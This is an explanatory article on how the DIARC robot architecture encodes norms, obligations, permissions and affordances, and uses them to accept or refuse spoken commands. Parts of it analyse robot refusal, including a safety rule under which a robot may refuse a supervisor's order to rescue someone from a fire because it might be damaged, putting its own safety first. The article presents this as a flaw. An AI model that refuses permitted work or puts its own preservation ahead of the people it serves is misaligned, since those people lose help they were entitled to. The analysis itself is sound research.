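# How the DIARC robot architecture represents, checks and explains norms

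## What DIARC is and where norms enter it

DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition) is a software architecture for robots that take instructions in ordinary spoken language and act on them. Matthias Scheutz and his co-workers develop it at Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory. It began at the University of Notre Dame. *DIARC* (Schermerhorn, Kramer and colleagues, 2006) presented the architecture as a platform for experiments on how people and robots interact.

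Briggs and Scheutz observed in *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015) that robots that refuse commands have mostly done so because they lacked the knowledge or physical ability to comply. A DIARC robot can also refuse a command because obeying it would violate a norm, and can give that norm as its reason. A norm is a rule about what an agent should, may or must not do in a given situation.

A second group, led by Tom Williams at the Colorado School of Mines, also builds on DIARC. Williams co-authored the architecture's main description, and the two groups jointly argued for robots that refuse in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021). DIARC's code is public, and the newest account of the architecture, Scheutz and Krause's *Bridging Cognitive Robotics and Generative AI Protocols* (2026), cites a GitHub repository.

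### Components and messages

*An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture* (Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes DIARC as an architecture scheme, a template that becomes a definite architecture, called an instance, only when someone has chosen the components and the links between them. Robots run these instances, which can differ widely. An arm that picks up knives runs a different instance from a pair of small humanoids that sit and stand, and even the components that the overview treats as central are optional. DIARC therefore checks norms only in instances whose designers supplied both the norms and the components that check them.

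A DIARC component is a separate program with one job, such as vision, parsing or managing goals. The components run in parallel with no common clock, each at the rate that suits its information, so vision can keep pace with the camera without waiting for slower processes. Older cognitive architectures, of which Soar and ACT-R are the best known, were built around a central set of if-then rules, and some run on a fixed cycle of 50 or 100 milliseconds.

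A component can represent information internally in any form, such as a map of eye-catching regions in the vision system or a grammatical graph in the parser, but components must exchange information as logical expressions. The basic unit of these expressions is the predicate, a statement about things, such as `mug(X)` ("X is a mug") or `on(X,Y)` ("X is on Y"). The vision component publishes a list of the predicates it can detect, and any other component that needs to find a red mug sends it a request made of `red(X)` and `mug(X)`. An underlying software layer, originally ADE and now TRADE, carries the messages.

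This common format makes general norms practical. A rule in logical form can combine a sonar reading, a speaker's rank and a planned movement, even though three different components supply them. But a norm can only mention things that some component turns into a predicate. This limit matters more with learned robot controllers. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes a system in which DIARC passes the user's commands to OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and words directly into arm movements. To get predicates, the system maps the network's internal activations to symbols and adds those to DIARC's store of beliefs. The system runs only in a simulator.

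The "affect" in the name refers to a requirement that every component represent how well or badly it is doing. The Goal Manager, which receives goals and supervises action, combines these evaluations and can use them to rank its goals. The obligation and permission rules that Briggs and Scheutz published do not use these evaluations.

Researchers have used DIARC in many experiments, some with autonomous robots and some with robots that a person operated remotely. So even when a robot ran DIARC, the software may not have made the decisions participants saw.

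### The path of an ordinary command

In the 2015 demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a person tells a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to sit down and then to stand up. Each time the robot answers "Okay" and does it. No norm prevents either action, so this is a simple example of how the architecture works. The table shows how the components process "Stand up", using predicates modeled on those of Briggs and Scheutz.

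| Component | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Sound | The text "stand up" |
| Parser | The text | Its literal meaning, `do(self, stand)` |
| Pragmatics | The literal meaning and the context | The speaker's intention, `want(person, do(self, stand))` |
| Dialogue | The intention | A new fact for the belief component, queries to it and the Goal Manager, and finally the wording of the reply |
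| Belief | The new fact | Whatever follows from it, here `goal(self, stand, P)`, where P is a priority |
| Goal Manager | The goal | Instructions to the robot's body, and a report of success or failure |
| Nao component | Instructions and wording | Movement and speech |

The parser uses a dictionary in which each entry holds a word, a grammatical category that determines what the word can combine with, and a function that yields part of a predicate. As the parser combines words, it also combines their functions, until it has a complete expression. If the command had been "pick up the knife", another component would have had to work out which object the speaker meant.

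Hand-written grammars are brittle, and language models have changed parsing more than any other part of the pipeline. *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures* (Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of adding a language model to DIARC. In the first, the model rewrites messy speech into simple English for the existing parser; in the second, it replaces the parser. The researchers had GPT-4 reword 300 plain commands and statements to resemble real speech, with hesitations, slips, mid-sentence corrections and polite indirectness. Replacing the parser worked better, contrary to their expectation, but it means nobody can consult a grammar to see why the robot understood a sentence as it did. This could be a serious problem for norms, because every later check applies to the predicate that the parser produced. If that predicate misrepresents the command, the robot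 can apply its norms correctly and still be judging something the speaker didn't ask for.

Pragmatics deals with the difference between what people say and what they intend. Its rules pair an utterance form, in a given context, with an intention. For example, "Could you stand up?" has the form of a question about ability, but it should lead to the same `want(...)` as the command "Stand up."

That `want(...)` describes the person's wish and does not commit the robot to anything. Briggs and Scheutz borrow the distinction between weak uptake (understanding what a speaker proposes) and strong uptake (accepting it) from the study of dialogue. Once the dialogue component has the intention, it checks whether the Goal Manager has any way to achieve what the person wants and whether the belief component can derive a goal from the robot's rules. The person's wish becomes the robot's goal only through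 this acceptance procedure.

For each goal, the Goal Manager starts an Action Interpreter, a process that looks for a suitable action in a long-term store. The action can be primitive, meaning that a single component can perform it directly, or a script of several actions. The Action Interpreter checks the action, runs it, and then confirms that it had the expected result. It does this by observation if a component can observe the result, and otherwise relies on the robot's stored information about the world.

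A DIARC robot can say "okay" before or after it has checked a command. In the 2015 procedure the robot says it only after every check has passed, so the word signals acceptance. The 2019 overview by Scheutz and colleagues describes an instance in which it comes much earlier. A person tells a robot to pick up a knife by the handle, and the dialogue component produces "OK" as soon as it has recognised a literal command, while the request is still on its way to the Goal Manager. The visual search then fails, and the robot adds, "But what is a handle?" In that instance "OK" means little more than "I heard a command", and an observer would be wrong to infer from it that the robot had consulted a norm.

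Briggs and Scheutz present their dialogues, which they filmed, as proofs of concept, and wrote that systematic evaluation was still to come.

### Norms, obligations, permissions and preconditions

Everyday norms vary in generality. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Malle and Scheutz give "don't eat with your fingers" as a concrete rule, politeness to the elderly as a principle in the middle, and respect and fairness as abstract values. Each level puts the one above it into practice. Which norms apply, and which matter most, depends on the place, the time of day, people's roles and what they are doing together. Eating with one's fingers, for example, is fine at a picnic. Malle and Scheutz concede that research offers little guidance on how the human mind represents all this, so robot designers have no complete model to follow.

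An obligation is something an agent must do. For example, a care robot may have to get a supervisor's consent before giving a patient medicine. Forbidding an action means imposing an obligation not to do it.

Permissions cover both what an agent may do and what it may leave undone. A dinner guest, for example, may take a second helping or decline it. Briggs and Scheutz base refusal on permission to leave something undone. In their rules, a robot that has an obligation to obey still doesn't adopt the goal if it also has permission not to.

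A precondition is a statement that must hold before an action can start. Scheutz and Krause give the example of DIARC's action for picking up an object, which has two preconditions, that the object is visible and that the robot can reach it. The effect of the action is that the robot is holding the object. A robot would naturally say "I can't" when a precondition fails and "I shouldn't" when a norm forbids the action. The software checks both as logical statements before the robot moves, and it is partly up to the designer whether a statement belongs in a precondition or a norm. For example, "there is solid floor ahead" could be a precondition for walking or part of a safety norm, and the choice affects what the robot can later give as its reason.

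### Why the designers wanted explicit norms

A robot can behave acceptably without representing any norms, as long as its programmers have foreseen the situation. Scheutz and Malle (2014), in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, argued that such foresight would stop being enough. Robots then in use had only implicit safeguards, such as avoiding collisions or following orders. They imagine a robot caring for a bedridden patient who wakes in severe pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot must first consult a remote supervisor, but the connection is down, so it will fail in a duty whatever it does. Explicit obligations would let the robot recognise that two duties conflict and account afterwards for the one it broke. They would not resolve the conflict, and Scheutz and Malle admit that reasoning with them may still leave the robot with no action it can perform.

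Behind this argument stands a broader account of what people expect of one another. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, divided moral competence into four components, and their 2015 paper made it five by separating vocabulary from norms:

1. a system of norms;
2. a moral vocabulary, the words and concepts for stating norms and for blaming, excusing or forgiving;
3. moral cognition and affect, which cover noticing that someone has broken a norm, judging how much blame they deserve, and responding emotionally;
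4. moral decision making and action, where norms constrain the agent's own choices;
5. moral communication, which includes criticising others and explaining or justifying oneself.

Malle and Scheutz ask which capacities would lead ordinary people to treat a robot as a moral agent. They leave aside whether a machine could "really" be one, and they don't use consciousness or free will as criteria. They suggest that the robot would need a system of norms and at least one of the other four elements. An agent can also be partly competent, for example able to judge an act but not to justify its own. The early DIARC work was partial in this way. It addressed action selection in 2014 and refusal with reasons in 2015, and mostly left out blame and moral emotion.

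DIARC's weak spot is the source of its norms, because its mechanisms for applying norms are only as good as the norms that someone has written down for it or taught it. In *Learning How to Behave*, a later restatement, Malle and Scheutz say it is impossible to program the whole network of human norms in advance, and they rate the moral competence of current robots as rudimentary at best.

### Where a norm can intervene

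A 2014 Brown University interview on moral robots includes a warning against building a single "moral module" into a robot, because human moral competence is not one thing either. DIARC fits that advice, since norms can affect a command at five points as it passes through the architecture, with different components responsible at each.

Norms first enter when the robot interprets what people say. Politeness is a norm, and the overview by Scheutz and colleagues cites experiments in which people spoke to robots more indirectly where social conventions were strong. A robot that took "Could you...?" literally would miss the command. When an utterance is ambiguous, the robot's clarifying question can also mislead. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) addresses this problem.

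The next step is goal adoption, which turns `want(...)` into `goal(...)`. The robot's rules determine whether the person has the authority to make the request and whether anything permits the robot to decline it. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) treats authority, ability and propriety as separate conditions, all of which must be met before the robot complies. A command that fails for lack of authority or propriety can be rejected before it reaches the Goal Manager.

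Some ways of reaching an acceptable goal may be unacceptable, so when the Action Interpreter selects an action, it checks that the action is not forbidden and would not bring about a forbidden state. Norms can also govern how a robot performs an action. For example, DIARC can represent the rule that a robot should grasp a knife by the handle to use it and by the blade to hand it to someone.

While an action runs, the Action Interpreter monitors the conditions that must hold throughout and cancels the action if one of them fails. Many of these conditions will have nothing to do with norms, but a designer can write a norm as one of them. The robot can then stop partway through an action that was acceptable when it began.

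Finally, norms enter when the robot explains what it did. A robot could produce a plausible reason afterwards that had no part in its action. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that a robot's explanations should track its actual decisions and cite the norms that determined them. An explanation that appeals to norms, and not merely to causes or abilities, is a justification. To give one honestly, the robot needs its norms in a form that it can both reason with and put into words.

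## How norms are written as rules in the robot's beliefs

DIARC has no standard form for a norm. Each component stores knowledge in its own way, so norms are stored in several places. The belief component holds some norms as inference rules. Others are conditions on a particular action, or entries in a list of forbidden actions and states. A separate affordance component keeps rules about how to handle objects. These formats come from papers published between 2015 and 2019, and later versions of the code may encode norms differently.

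Where a designer puts a norm determines what it governs and whether it can hold by degrees.

| Place | General form | What it governs | Degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief component | If these facts hold, this obligation or permission follows | Whether the robot takes on a goal | No |
| Conditions on an action | This must be true before or during the action | That action, wherever it occurs | No |
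| Forbidden actions and states | Never do this, or never bring this about | All actions | No |
| Affordance component | Given this feature and this context, this way of acting is open | Which object to use and how to hold it | Yes |

### Obligations that depend on who is asking

The rules that Briggs and Scheutz published in 2015 derive the robot's obligations from the speaker's role. In these rules α is the robot, β is the person and φ is what the person wants, for example that the robot has moved forward one metre. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "it follows that". This is the rule for supervisors:

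```
want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ)  ⇒  obl_R1(α, β, φ)
```

If a person who is the robot's superior wants φ, and φ is not a goal reserved for administrators, then the robot has an obligation to that person to achieve φ. The label R1 marks the role that the obligation comes from. Briggs and Scheutz let `want` cover wishes that the robot infers as well as orders, so a supervisor's hint can create as strong an obligation as a command if the pragmatics component recognises it.

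A second rule covers the reserved goals:

```
want(β, φ) ∧ role(β, adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ)  ⇒  obl_R2(α, β, φ)
```

A third rule collects the results:

```
obl_R1(α, β, φ) ∨ ... ∨ obl_Rn(α, β, φ)  ⇒  obl(α, φ)
```

One role-based obligation is enough to give the robot an obligation to achieve φ. This new obligation does not name the person, β, so the robot has to go back to the earlier predicates to say whom it is obeying.

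Briggs and Scheutz write that the robot must perform an administrator's reserved goals "as well", which suggests that an administrator has all of a supervisor's powers and more. The printed rules don't guarantee this. If the belief component lists someone as an administrator but not as a superior, that person can command a reserved goal but can't tell the robot to sit down. The table applies the rules literally. Briggs and Scheutz give no example of a reserved goal, so the one here is an illustration.

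| Role in the robot's beliefs | "Walk forward" (ordinary) | "Switch off your obstacle detection" (reserved) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor only | Obliged | Not obliged |
| Administrator only | Not obliged | Obliged |
| Both | Obliged | Obliged |
| Neither | Not obliged | Not obliged |

If a visitor with neither role says "Walk forward," the robot understands the command and stores the visitor's wish. But neither role rule applies, so the belief component can derive no obligation and therefore no goal. The robot refuses, even if it knows how to walk and the floor is clear. Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this kind of refusal in a filmed scene with an obstacle.

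The robot refuses visitors' requests because no rule obliges it to comply, not because a rule forbids it. With only these two role rules, it would also ignore a visitor who had fallen and asked for help. A designer could fix this by adding another role rule, since the collecting rule accepts any number of them. A harder problem is that both role rules begin with somebody's `want`, so they give the robot no standing duties, such as mopping up a spill that nobody has mentioned.

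### What the robot infers from a missing fact

The supervisor rule requires that φ is *not* a reserved goal, but a designer is unlikely to have stored that fact for every goal. In Briggs and Scheutz's table-edge dialogue, the robot had no stored fact about a drop ahead, so it derived no danger and at first took on the goal of walking forward. This suggests that the belief component treats whatever it can't prove as false. Logic programmers call this negation as failure, though Briggs and Scheutz don't use the term.

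If the same holds for roles and reserved goals, a designer's omission can make the robot either too strict or too permissive. The robot refuses Ann's commands if the designer forgets to record that she is a supervisor, and she will complain. But if the designer forgets to mark a goal as reserved, every supervisor can command it, and the mistake may go unnoticed until one of them does.

### Conditions and prohibitions on actions

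A norm can be one of the conditions attached to an action. For instance, a care robot's action for handing over a hot drink could have the precondition `awake(patient)`. The robot checks the steps of a script in much the same way as the whole script, so a condition on a simple action also applies in every script that includes that action. But the condition doesn't prevent a different action with the same bad result, such as putting the cup down on the blanket, because the robot checks it only for handovers.

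A forbidden state covers that case, because it applies whatever action leads to it. The designer would forbid the state in which the patient is scalded, and the Action Interpreter would reject any action whose expected result is that state. Scheutz and colleagues connect this check with "social norms and core rules", but they don't give a syntax for the entries. Like the role rules, both formats either forbid an action or don't.

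### Rules about how to handle things

An affordance is something that an object lets an agent do, as a chair affords sitting. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term for what animals and people perceive in their surroundings. Sarathy and Scheutz (2018), in *A Logic-Based Computational Framework for Inferring Cognitive Affordances*, widened it to include custom and setting. A hammer in a toolbox and a hammer on display in a museum may have the same shape and weight, but only one of them is there for people to pick up. Their rules have this form:

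```
f ∧ c  ⇒[α, β]  a
```

Here f is a feature the robot can perceive, c is the context and a is the affordance. The letters α and β no longer stand for the robot and the person, as they did in the role rules, but for numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence. The weight of evidence for the rule is α, the weight against it is 1 − β, and the gap between α and β is what the evidence leaves open. A rule with [1, 1] is true, a rule with [0, 0] is false, and [0, 1] means that the robot has no evidence either way. The affordance component can therefore represent not knowing whether a rule is true, whereas the belief component in the table-edge dialogue treated a missing fact as false.

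Sarathy and Scheutz wrote 18 such rules for a kitchen helper. This one covers handing something over:

```
near(O, G, funcPart(O)) ∧ task(X, give, O) ∧ domain(X, kitchen)
    ⇒[0.8, 0.9]  graspable(X, O, funcPart(O))
```

Under one rule, a robot working in a kitchen can grasp an object by its functional part if there are grasp points near that part and the robot's task is to give the object to someone. For a knife, this part is the blade, which leaves the handle free for the other person. A matching rule for the task `use` selects the handle. More specific versions of both rules, for a clean knife, raise the interval to [0.95, 0.95]. A general rule that ignores the task allows the handle with an interval of only [0.55, 0.95]. Sarathy and Scheutz chose the numbers by hand so that more specific rules carry more certainty. The predicate `graspable` has to cover both what is physically possible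 and what is proper.

In the worked example, a cook called Julia asks the robot for something clean to cut a tomato with. The robot is certain that it is in a kitchen and 0.95 sure that its task is giving. It sees a knife and is 0.95 sure that the edge is sharp. It also has a rule, with interval [0.8, 1], that sharp things in kitchens are suitable for cutting. Multiplying the lower bounds gives 0.95 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.76. The upper bound stays at 1 because the robot has no evidence that the knife is unsuitable. The robot therefore concludes that the knife affords cutting, with interval [0.76, 1].

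To decide whether that is good enough to act on, the robot reduces the interval to a single confidence measure, λ. The DIARC overview credits it to Núñez, Dabarera and colleagues (2013), in *DS-Based Uncertain Implication Rules for Inference and Fusion Applications*, who introduced a measure of ambiguity for this kind of reasoning. Sarathy and Scheutz's formula simplifies to:

```
λ = 1 + p·log2(p) + q·log2(q)
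with p = β / (1 + β − α) and q = 1 − p
```

For [0.76, 1], p is 1/1.24, or about 0.806, and q is about 0.194. The two logarithmic terms are −0.250 and −0.459, and λ is 0.29. The robot accepts an affordance if λ is above a threshold Λ(c), which can vary with the context. It would accept the knife as something to cut with if the threshold were 0.25, but not if it were 0.5. Sarathy and Scheutz suppose that the robot might then grasp the knife because it is confident about cutting, which requires a low threshold, below 0.29 on a scale where 1 is certainty.

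λ measures only how settled a matter is, so it equals 1 both for [0, 0] (settled as false) and for [1, 1] (settled as true). A program that applied only the threshold would accept a grip that the evidence showed to be wrong, so it also has to check that the evidence favours the grip.

The intervals for the two grips are very close. The blade gets [0.98, 0.99] with λ = 0.88, and the handle gets [0.96, 0.99] with λ = 0.78. One reason is that other rules allow the robot to grasp either part of any object that nobody is using. The handover norm therefore makes the blade score somewhat higher but doesn't rule out the handle, and whether the robot behaves properly depends on how the Goal Manager uses the scores. Once the robot holds the knife, it sees that the blade is dirty. Washing the knife and giving it to Julia now have the same interval, [0.9, 1], although Julia asked for something clean.

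Sarathy and Scheutz supplied the perceptual values in this example themselves, so the example tests only the reasoning. On a real robot, a camera would have to produce those values.

### Comparing a plan with remembered cases

A kitchen assistant can hold a knife correctly and still alarm the cook by walking up behind them with it. In the position paper *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) proposed combining affordance rules with a different way of storing norms, as verdicts on remembered situations. They had started to integrate the affordance rules into DIARC, but the rest was a proposal with a worked example.

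Before each step of a plan, the robot would compare the situation with scenarios in its memory, using a program that matches them by structure. If the closest match is morally acceptable, the robot would go ahead. If not, it would change the plan and compare again. For the robot approaching with a knife, the closest match is a scenario in which someone comes up from behind and strikes a person with a baseball bat, with a similarity score of 0.4465. A surprise bouquet of flowers scores 0.4285, and a person who carries a hot saucepan past others and warns them scores 0.2910. The bat scenario is a violation, so the robot adds a warning to its plan. The saucepan scenario then becomes the closest match, and the robot may proceed.

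This would let a robot judge situations that no rule mentions. But the verdict in the example depends on a difference of 0.018 between the scores for the bat and the flowers, and the scores have no fixed scale. If the flowers had ranked first, the procedure would have classified walking up behind the cook with a knife and saying nothing as acceptable.

### Teaching the robot a norm by telling it

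The 2018 kitchen rules also didn't connect predicates such as `cutWith` to anything a robot could do. *Learning Cognitive Affordances for Objects from Natural Language Instruction* (Sarathy, Oosterveld and colleagues, 2018) made that connection in DIARC and let people add rules by speaking. For example, Sam, whom the robot trusts, could tell it, "To pass a knife grab the knife by the blade."

1. The parser turns the sentence into `implies(pass(self, knife), graspObject(self, partOf(blade, knife)), high)`. The word `high` stands for a preset confidence of 0.95.
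2. A pragmatic rule interprets a statement as a wish that the listener believe it, which gives `wantBelieve(Sam, self, implies(...))`.
3. The dialogue component checks that Sam is a trusted source. It then stores the `implies` fact in the belief component, and the robot acknowledges the instruction.
4. When the Goal Manager next consults the affordance component about an action, that component collects any new `implies` facts and rewrites them as affordance rules. Passing becomes the context, the knife becomes the feature, and gripping the blade becomes the affordance, with the interval [0.95, 1].

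The robot can use the rule straight away. If someone has also taught it that knives are for cutting, and then says "Pass me something used for cutting", it looks for a knife. Its grasping software generates possible grips all over the knife, and the new rule restricts the choice to those on the blade.

The researchers tested this in simulation with eight household objects. They taught the robot 32 rules, showed it ten random scenes and gave it 15 commands in each, then repeated the test with a second set of rules. The robot chose correctly every time. The researchers expected this because the simulation had no sensor noise and the rules had clearly separated confidence values. The result confirms that the logic works, but it doesn't show how well the robot sees. They also filmed a demonstration on a PR2, a two-armed research robot.

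The second set of rules reversed the ranking of objects for each use, which made a shoe the best object for containing something, so the robot chose the shoe. The procedure's only safeguard against a senseless rule is the check on the speaker, so a robot taught this way can't tell a custom from a joke. It also learns only about the object that the speaker named. Learning to pass a knife safely, for example, doesn't teach it how to pass a screwdriver. The researchers left that kind of generalisation to future work.

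### How the formats compare with human norms

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, which enough people in the community follow and demand that others follow. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other, while putting milk in it is only a common preference because nobody demands it. The paper derives six requirements for artificial agents from this definition and some preliminary studies. It doesn't assess DIARC against these requirements, but DIARC's published formats allow a comparison.

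| Requirement | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions that each affect planning | Mostly | Obligations create goals, forbidden states stop actions, and permissions let the robot decline, but no single format covers all three |
| Sensitivity to context | Partly | Affordance rules have a place for context, but other components must supply it |
| An estimate of how many people follow the norm | No | No format has a place for it |
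| A graded measure of how strongly people demand it | No | The intervals measure certainty |
| Resolving conflicts by strength of demand | Not in these formats | Scheutz's group did related work with norms in temporal logic |
| An organised network of norms | Barely | The affordance component loads rules by context, but the rules have no links to one another |

Every rule in DIARC's belief and affordance components is a logical statement that other components can inspect. By contrast, Malle and colleagues object that robots which learn behaviour from examples or rewards usually end up without any representation of a norm. Such a robot can't state what it has learned or notice that two norms conflict.

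Human norms depend heavily on context. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. Affordance rules can express this dependence. In a second experiment, Sarathy and Scheutz modelled when to hand something over in four settings. A carer should wait until a patient is looking before handing over a glass of water, even if the patient is already reaching for it. A mechanic under a car may never look up, so an outstretched hand matters more, and people passing buckets at a fire hardly need a signal. But the rules work only if the robot already knows which setting it is in. In the kitchen example another component supplies that fact, and in the instruction experiments the robot takes the context from the verb in the command. Malle and colleagues judged in 2019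 that artificial agents could not recognise such contexts from a scene. Today's vision-language models, developed since then, might now supply the missing input.

The interval [α, β] in DIARC's affordance rules measures how sure the robot is that a rule holds, not how strong the norm is. Malle and colleagues suggest a similar-looking scale for strength, on which 0 means forbidden, 0.5 optional and 1 required, with an interval around the value to show how prevalent the norm is. Sureness and strength can differ. A person can be quite sure of a weak norm, such as keeping one's elbows off the table, and unsure of a strong one, such as whether visitors to a particular temple must take off their shoes. For the instruction system, Sarathy and colleagues suggest that the confidence value could reflect the speaker's wording, the robot's trust in the speaker, errors in speech recognition, or a mixture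 of these. In their simulation "generally" means 0.95 and "sometimes" means 0.5, but no separate value distinguishes "people frown on it" from "it is forbidden". If two rules conflicted and the robot had only these numbers, it would break the one it was less sure of, even if people cared about that one far more.

DIARC's rules don't represent community demand. Under the 2019 definition, Sam's statement about knives is at most one piece of evidence that a norm exists, but DIARC stores it as a rule with 0.95 confidence because it trusts Sam. Malle and colleagues would have the designer make a first estimate of how many people follow a norm, and have the robot correct it by watching people and asking them. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) had already listed continuous updating among the basic properties of the human norm system.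 A DIARC robot could ask ten people in the kitchen how they pass a knife, but its rules have no place to record that seven of them do it by the blade.

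## How the robot decides whether to adopt a commanded goal

The robot uses the obligations and permissions in its belief component mainly when deciding whether to adopt a goal. Briggs and Scheutz published a rule for this step in 2015, along with the procedure the robot follows to decide whether to answer "okay" or refuse.

### Five conditions for accepting a command

Linguists use the term felicity conditions for the circumstances that determine whether someone can and should do what another person asks. Briggs and Scheutz listed five that a robot should check before it agrees to do X:

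1. Knowledge: does it know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X now, and is it normally able to?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do X right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do X?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing X violate a norm?

A robot with broken arms fails the capacity condition for lifting a box, and a robot busy with another job fails the timing condition. The knowledge condition is more complicated if the robot can learn, because a robot that doesn't know how to do X should then also consider whether it could learn, who could teach it and whether the person who gave the command would wait that long. Briggs and Scheutz raised these questions in 2015 but left them open.

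In 2021, Briggs and colleagues argued only for the conditions on role and permissibility, because few people would object to a robot that refuses for lack of ability or time. They used invented scenes in which a robot obeys when it shouldn't. In one, a stranger in the street says "Please follow me," and the robot does. In another, a care-home resident asks the robot to come to her room, and it leaves the common area where it should have stayed available. In a third, a contractor asks for one more floor plank, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence.

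The 2015 role rules handle only the stranger's case. If the designer has recorded the resident as the robot's superior, any ordinary wish of hers creates an obligation, because the rules don't include the robot's current post. The contractor's goal is unobjectionable, but the robot achieves it in the wrong way, which goal adoption can't prevent.

To show why permissibility matters, Briggs and colleagues imagine a person ordering a robot to walk off a cliff. If the order is a mistake, the robot's objection alerts the person to the misunderstanding, and if it is malicious, refusing may save the robot for its owners and the rest of the team.

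### From command to reply

The dialogue component works through four questions before the robot answers:

1. **Is this a command for me?** The dialogue component searches the results of the pragmatic analysis for a predicate such as `want(person, do(self, φ))`, where φ is the outcome that the person wants.
2. **Do I know how to do it?** It asks the Goal Manager for a script or plan that achieves φ. If there is none, the robot says, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that."
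3. **Does my reasoning support the goal?** It asks the belief component whether `goal(self, φ, P)` follows from the robot's rules, with any priority P. If not, it looks for the facts responsible and builds a refusal from them.
4. **Did the goal fail?** By this point the Goal Manager already has the goal. If the goal has failed, the dialogue component asks for the reason and puts it into the refusal. If the Goal Manager has no reason to offer, the robot says only, "Sorry, I cannot do that." If the goal hasn't failed, the robot says "Okay."

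One question here covers only knowledge, while the question about the robot's reasoning covers both role and permissibility. No question covers capacity or timing, so a problem with either can apparently show up only when a goal fails. If a visitor without authority orders a robot with broken arms to lift a box, the robot refuses because it has no obligation to do so, before its broken arms could make the goal fail.

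Timing is the least developed of the five conditions. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) object that Briggs and Scheutz overlook how a command might interfere with the robot's own schedule. The objection applies to the published rules, although the list of conditions does include priority and timing. None of the rules compares a new goal with the goals the robot already has, and none sets the priority P that appears in the goal predicate.

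Briggs and Scheutz's flowchart also includes a step that deletes the person's `want` from the belief component. If this follows a refusal, as seems likely, the robot doesn't keep the command for later, and a person who removes the obstacle has to give the command again.

### The goal-adoption rule

The rule that decides the question about the robot's reasoning is short:

```
obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ)  ⇒  goal(α, φ)
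```

The robot α adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to achieve φ and has no permission to leave φ undone. The obligation comes from the role rules. Many norms could in principle supply the permission, but Briggs and Scheutz wrote only one, for safety. In their notation ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every":

```
∃α: hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(α)))  ⇒  unsafe(φ)
unsafe(φ)  ⇒  ∀α: per(α, ¬φ)
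```

An outcome is unsafe if it might harm anyone, and anyone may decline to bring about an unsafe outcome. Scheutz put the same rule into plain words in *Why robots need to be able to say no* (The Conversation, 2016), writing that if an action could cause harm, "then you are allowed to not perform it."

Being allowed not to do something is weaker than being forbidden to do it. A volunteer firefighter who is allowed to stay out of a collapsing house can still choose to go in. But the rule blocks a commanded goal whenever the robot has permission to decline it, so that permission has the same result as a prohibition.

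The difference matters when a goal doesn't come from somebody's wish. Suppose a designer adds a rule that gives the robot the goal of reaching its charger whenever its battery is low. The robot might derive that reaching the charger is unsafe and that it is permitted not to do so, but the permission would have no effect, because it appears only in the rule for obligations that start from somebody's wish. A forbidden state would stop the robot from acting on either kind of goal, provided that the Action Interpreter could foresee that the action would lead to that state.

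The safety rule also doesn't distinguish degrees of harm or risk. A scratch on the robot and a stab wound in a cook's back both count as harm, and `possibly` covers any risk, however small. The rule also leaves out harm that would result from doing nothing. If a supervisor ordered the robot to drag someone out of a burning room, and the robot's rules included one that heat might damage it, the robot would have permission to refuse and would therefore refuse.

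This reverses one of the priorities in Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which Briggs and Scheutz discuss in *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, their Scientific American article about the work. Asimov's robots must protect themselves unless that would mean disobeying an order. Such a robot would walk off a table if told to, whereas the DIARC robot may put its own safety first.

### Obligation without a duty to act

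In most formal treatments of obligation, the second half of the goal-adoption rule would be redundant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional definition, on which something is permissible exactly when its opposite is not obligatory. Applied to leaving φ undone, the definition gives:

```
per(¬φ)   =  ¬obl(¬¬φ)  =  ¬obl(φ)
¬per(¬φ)  =  obl(φ)
```

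So "the robot has no permission to leave φ undone" would mean the same as "the robot has an obligation to achieve φ", and the rule would reduce to "adopt whatever you have an obligation to do." A robot with both an obligation to walk and permission not to walk would hold contradictory beliefs. Briggs and Scheutz seem to have recognized this, since they describe the second half of the rule as checking that there is no "deontic contradiction".

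Their rule makes sense if permissions are facts in their own right, and logicians have developed systems that treat them that way. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes weak permission, which exists when no obligation to the contrary can be proved, from strong permission, which a norm states explicitly. In the paper's example, a customer who places an order has to pay unless the seller already owes the customer the same amount. The norm about the debt explicitly permits the customer not to pay, as an exception to the duty.

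Only strong permission can change the outcome of DIARC's rule. Under weak permission, the robot may leave φ undone only if it can't derive an obligation to achieve φ, and without that obligation the rule already fails.

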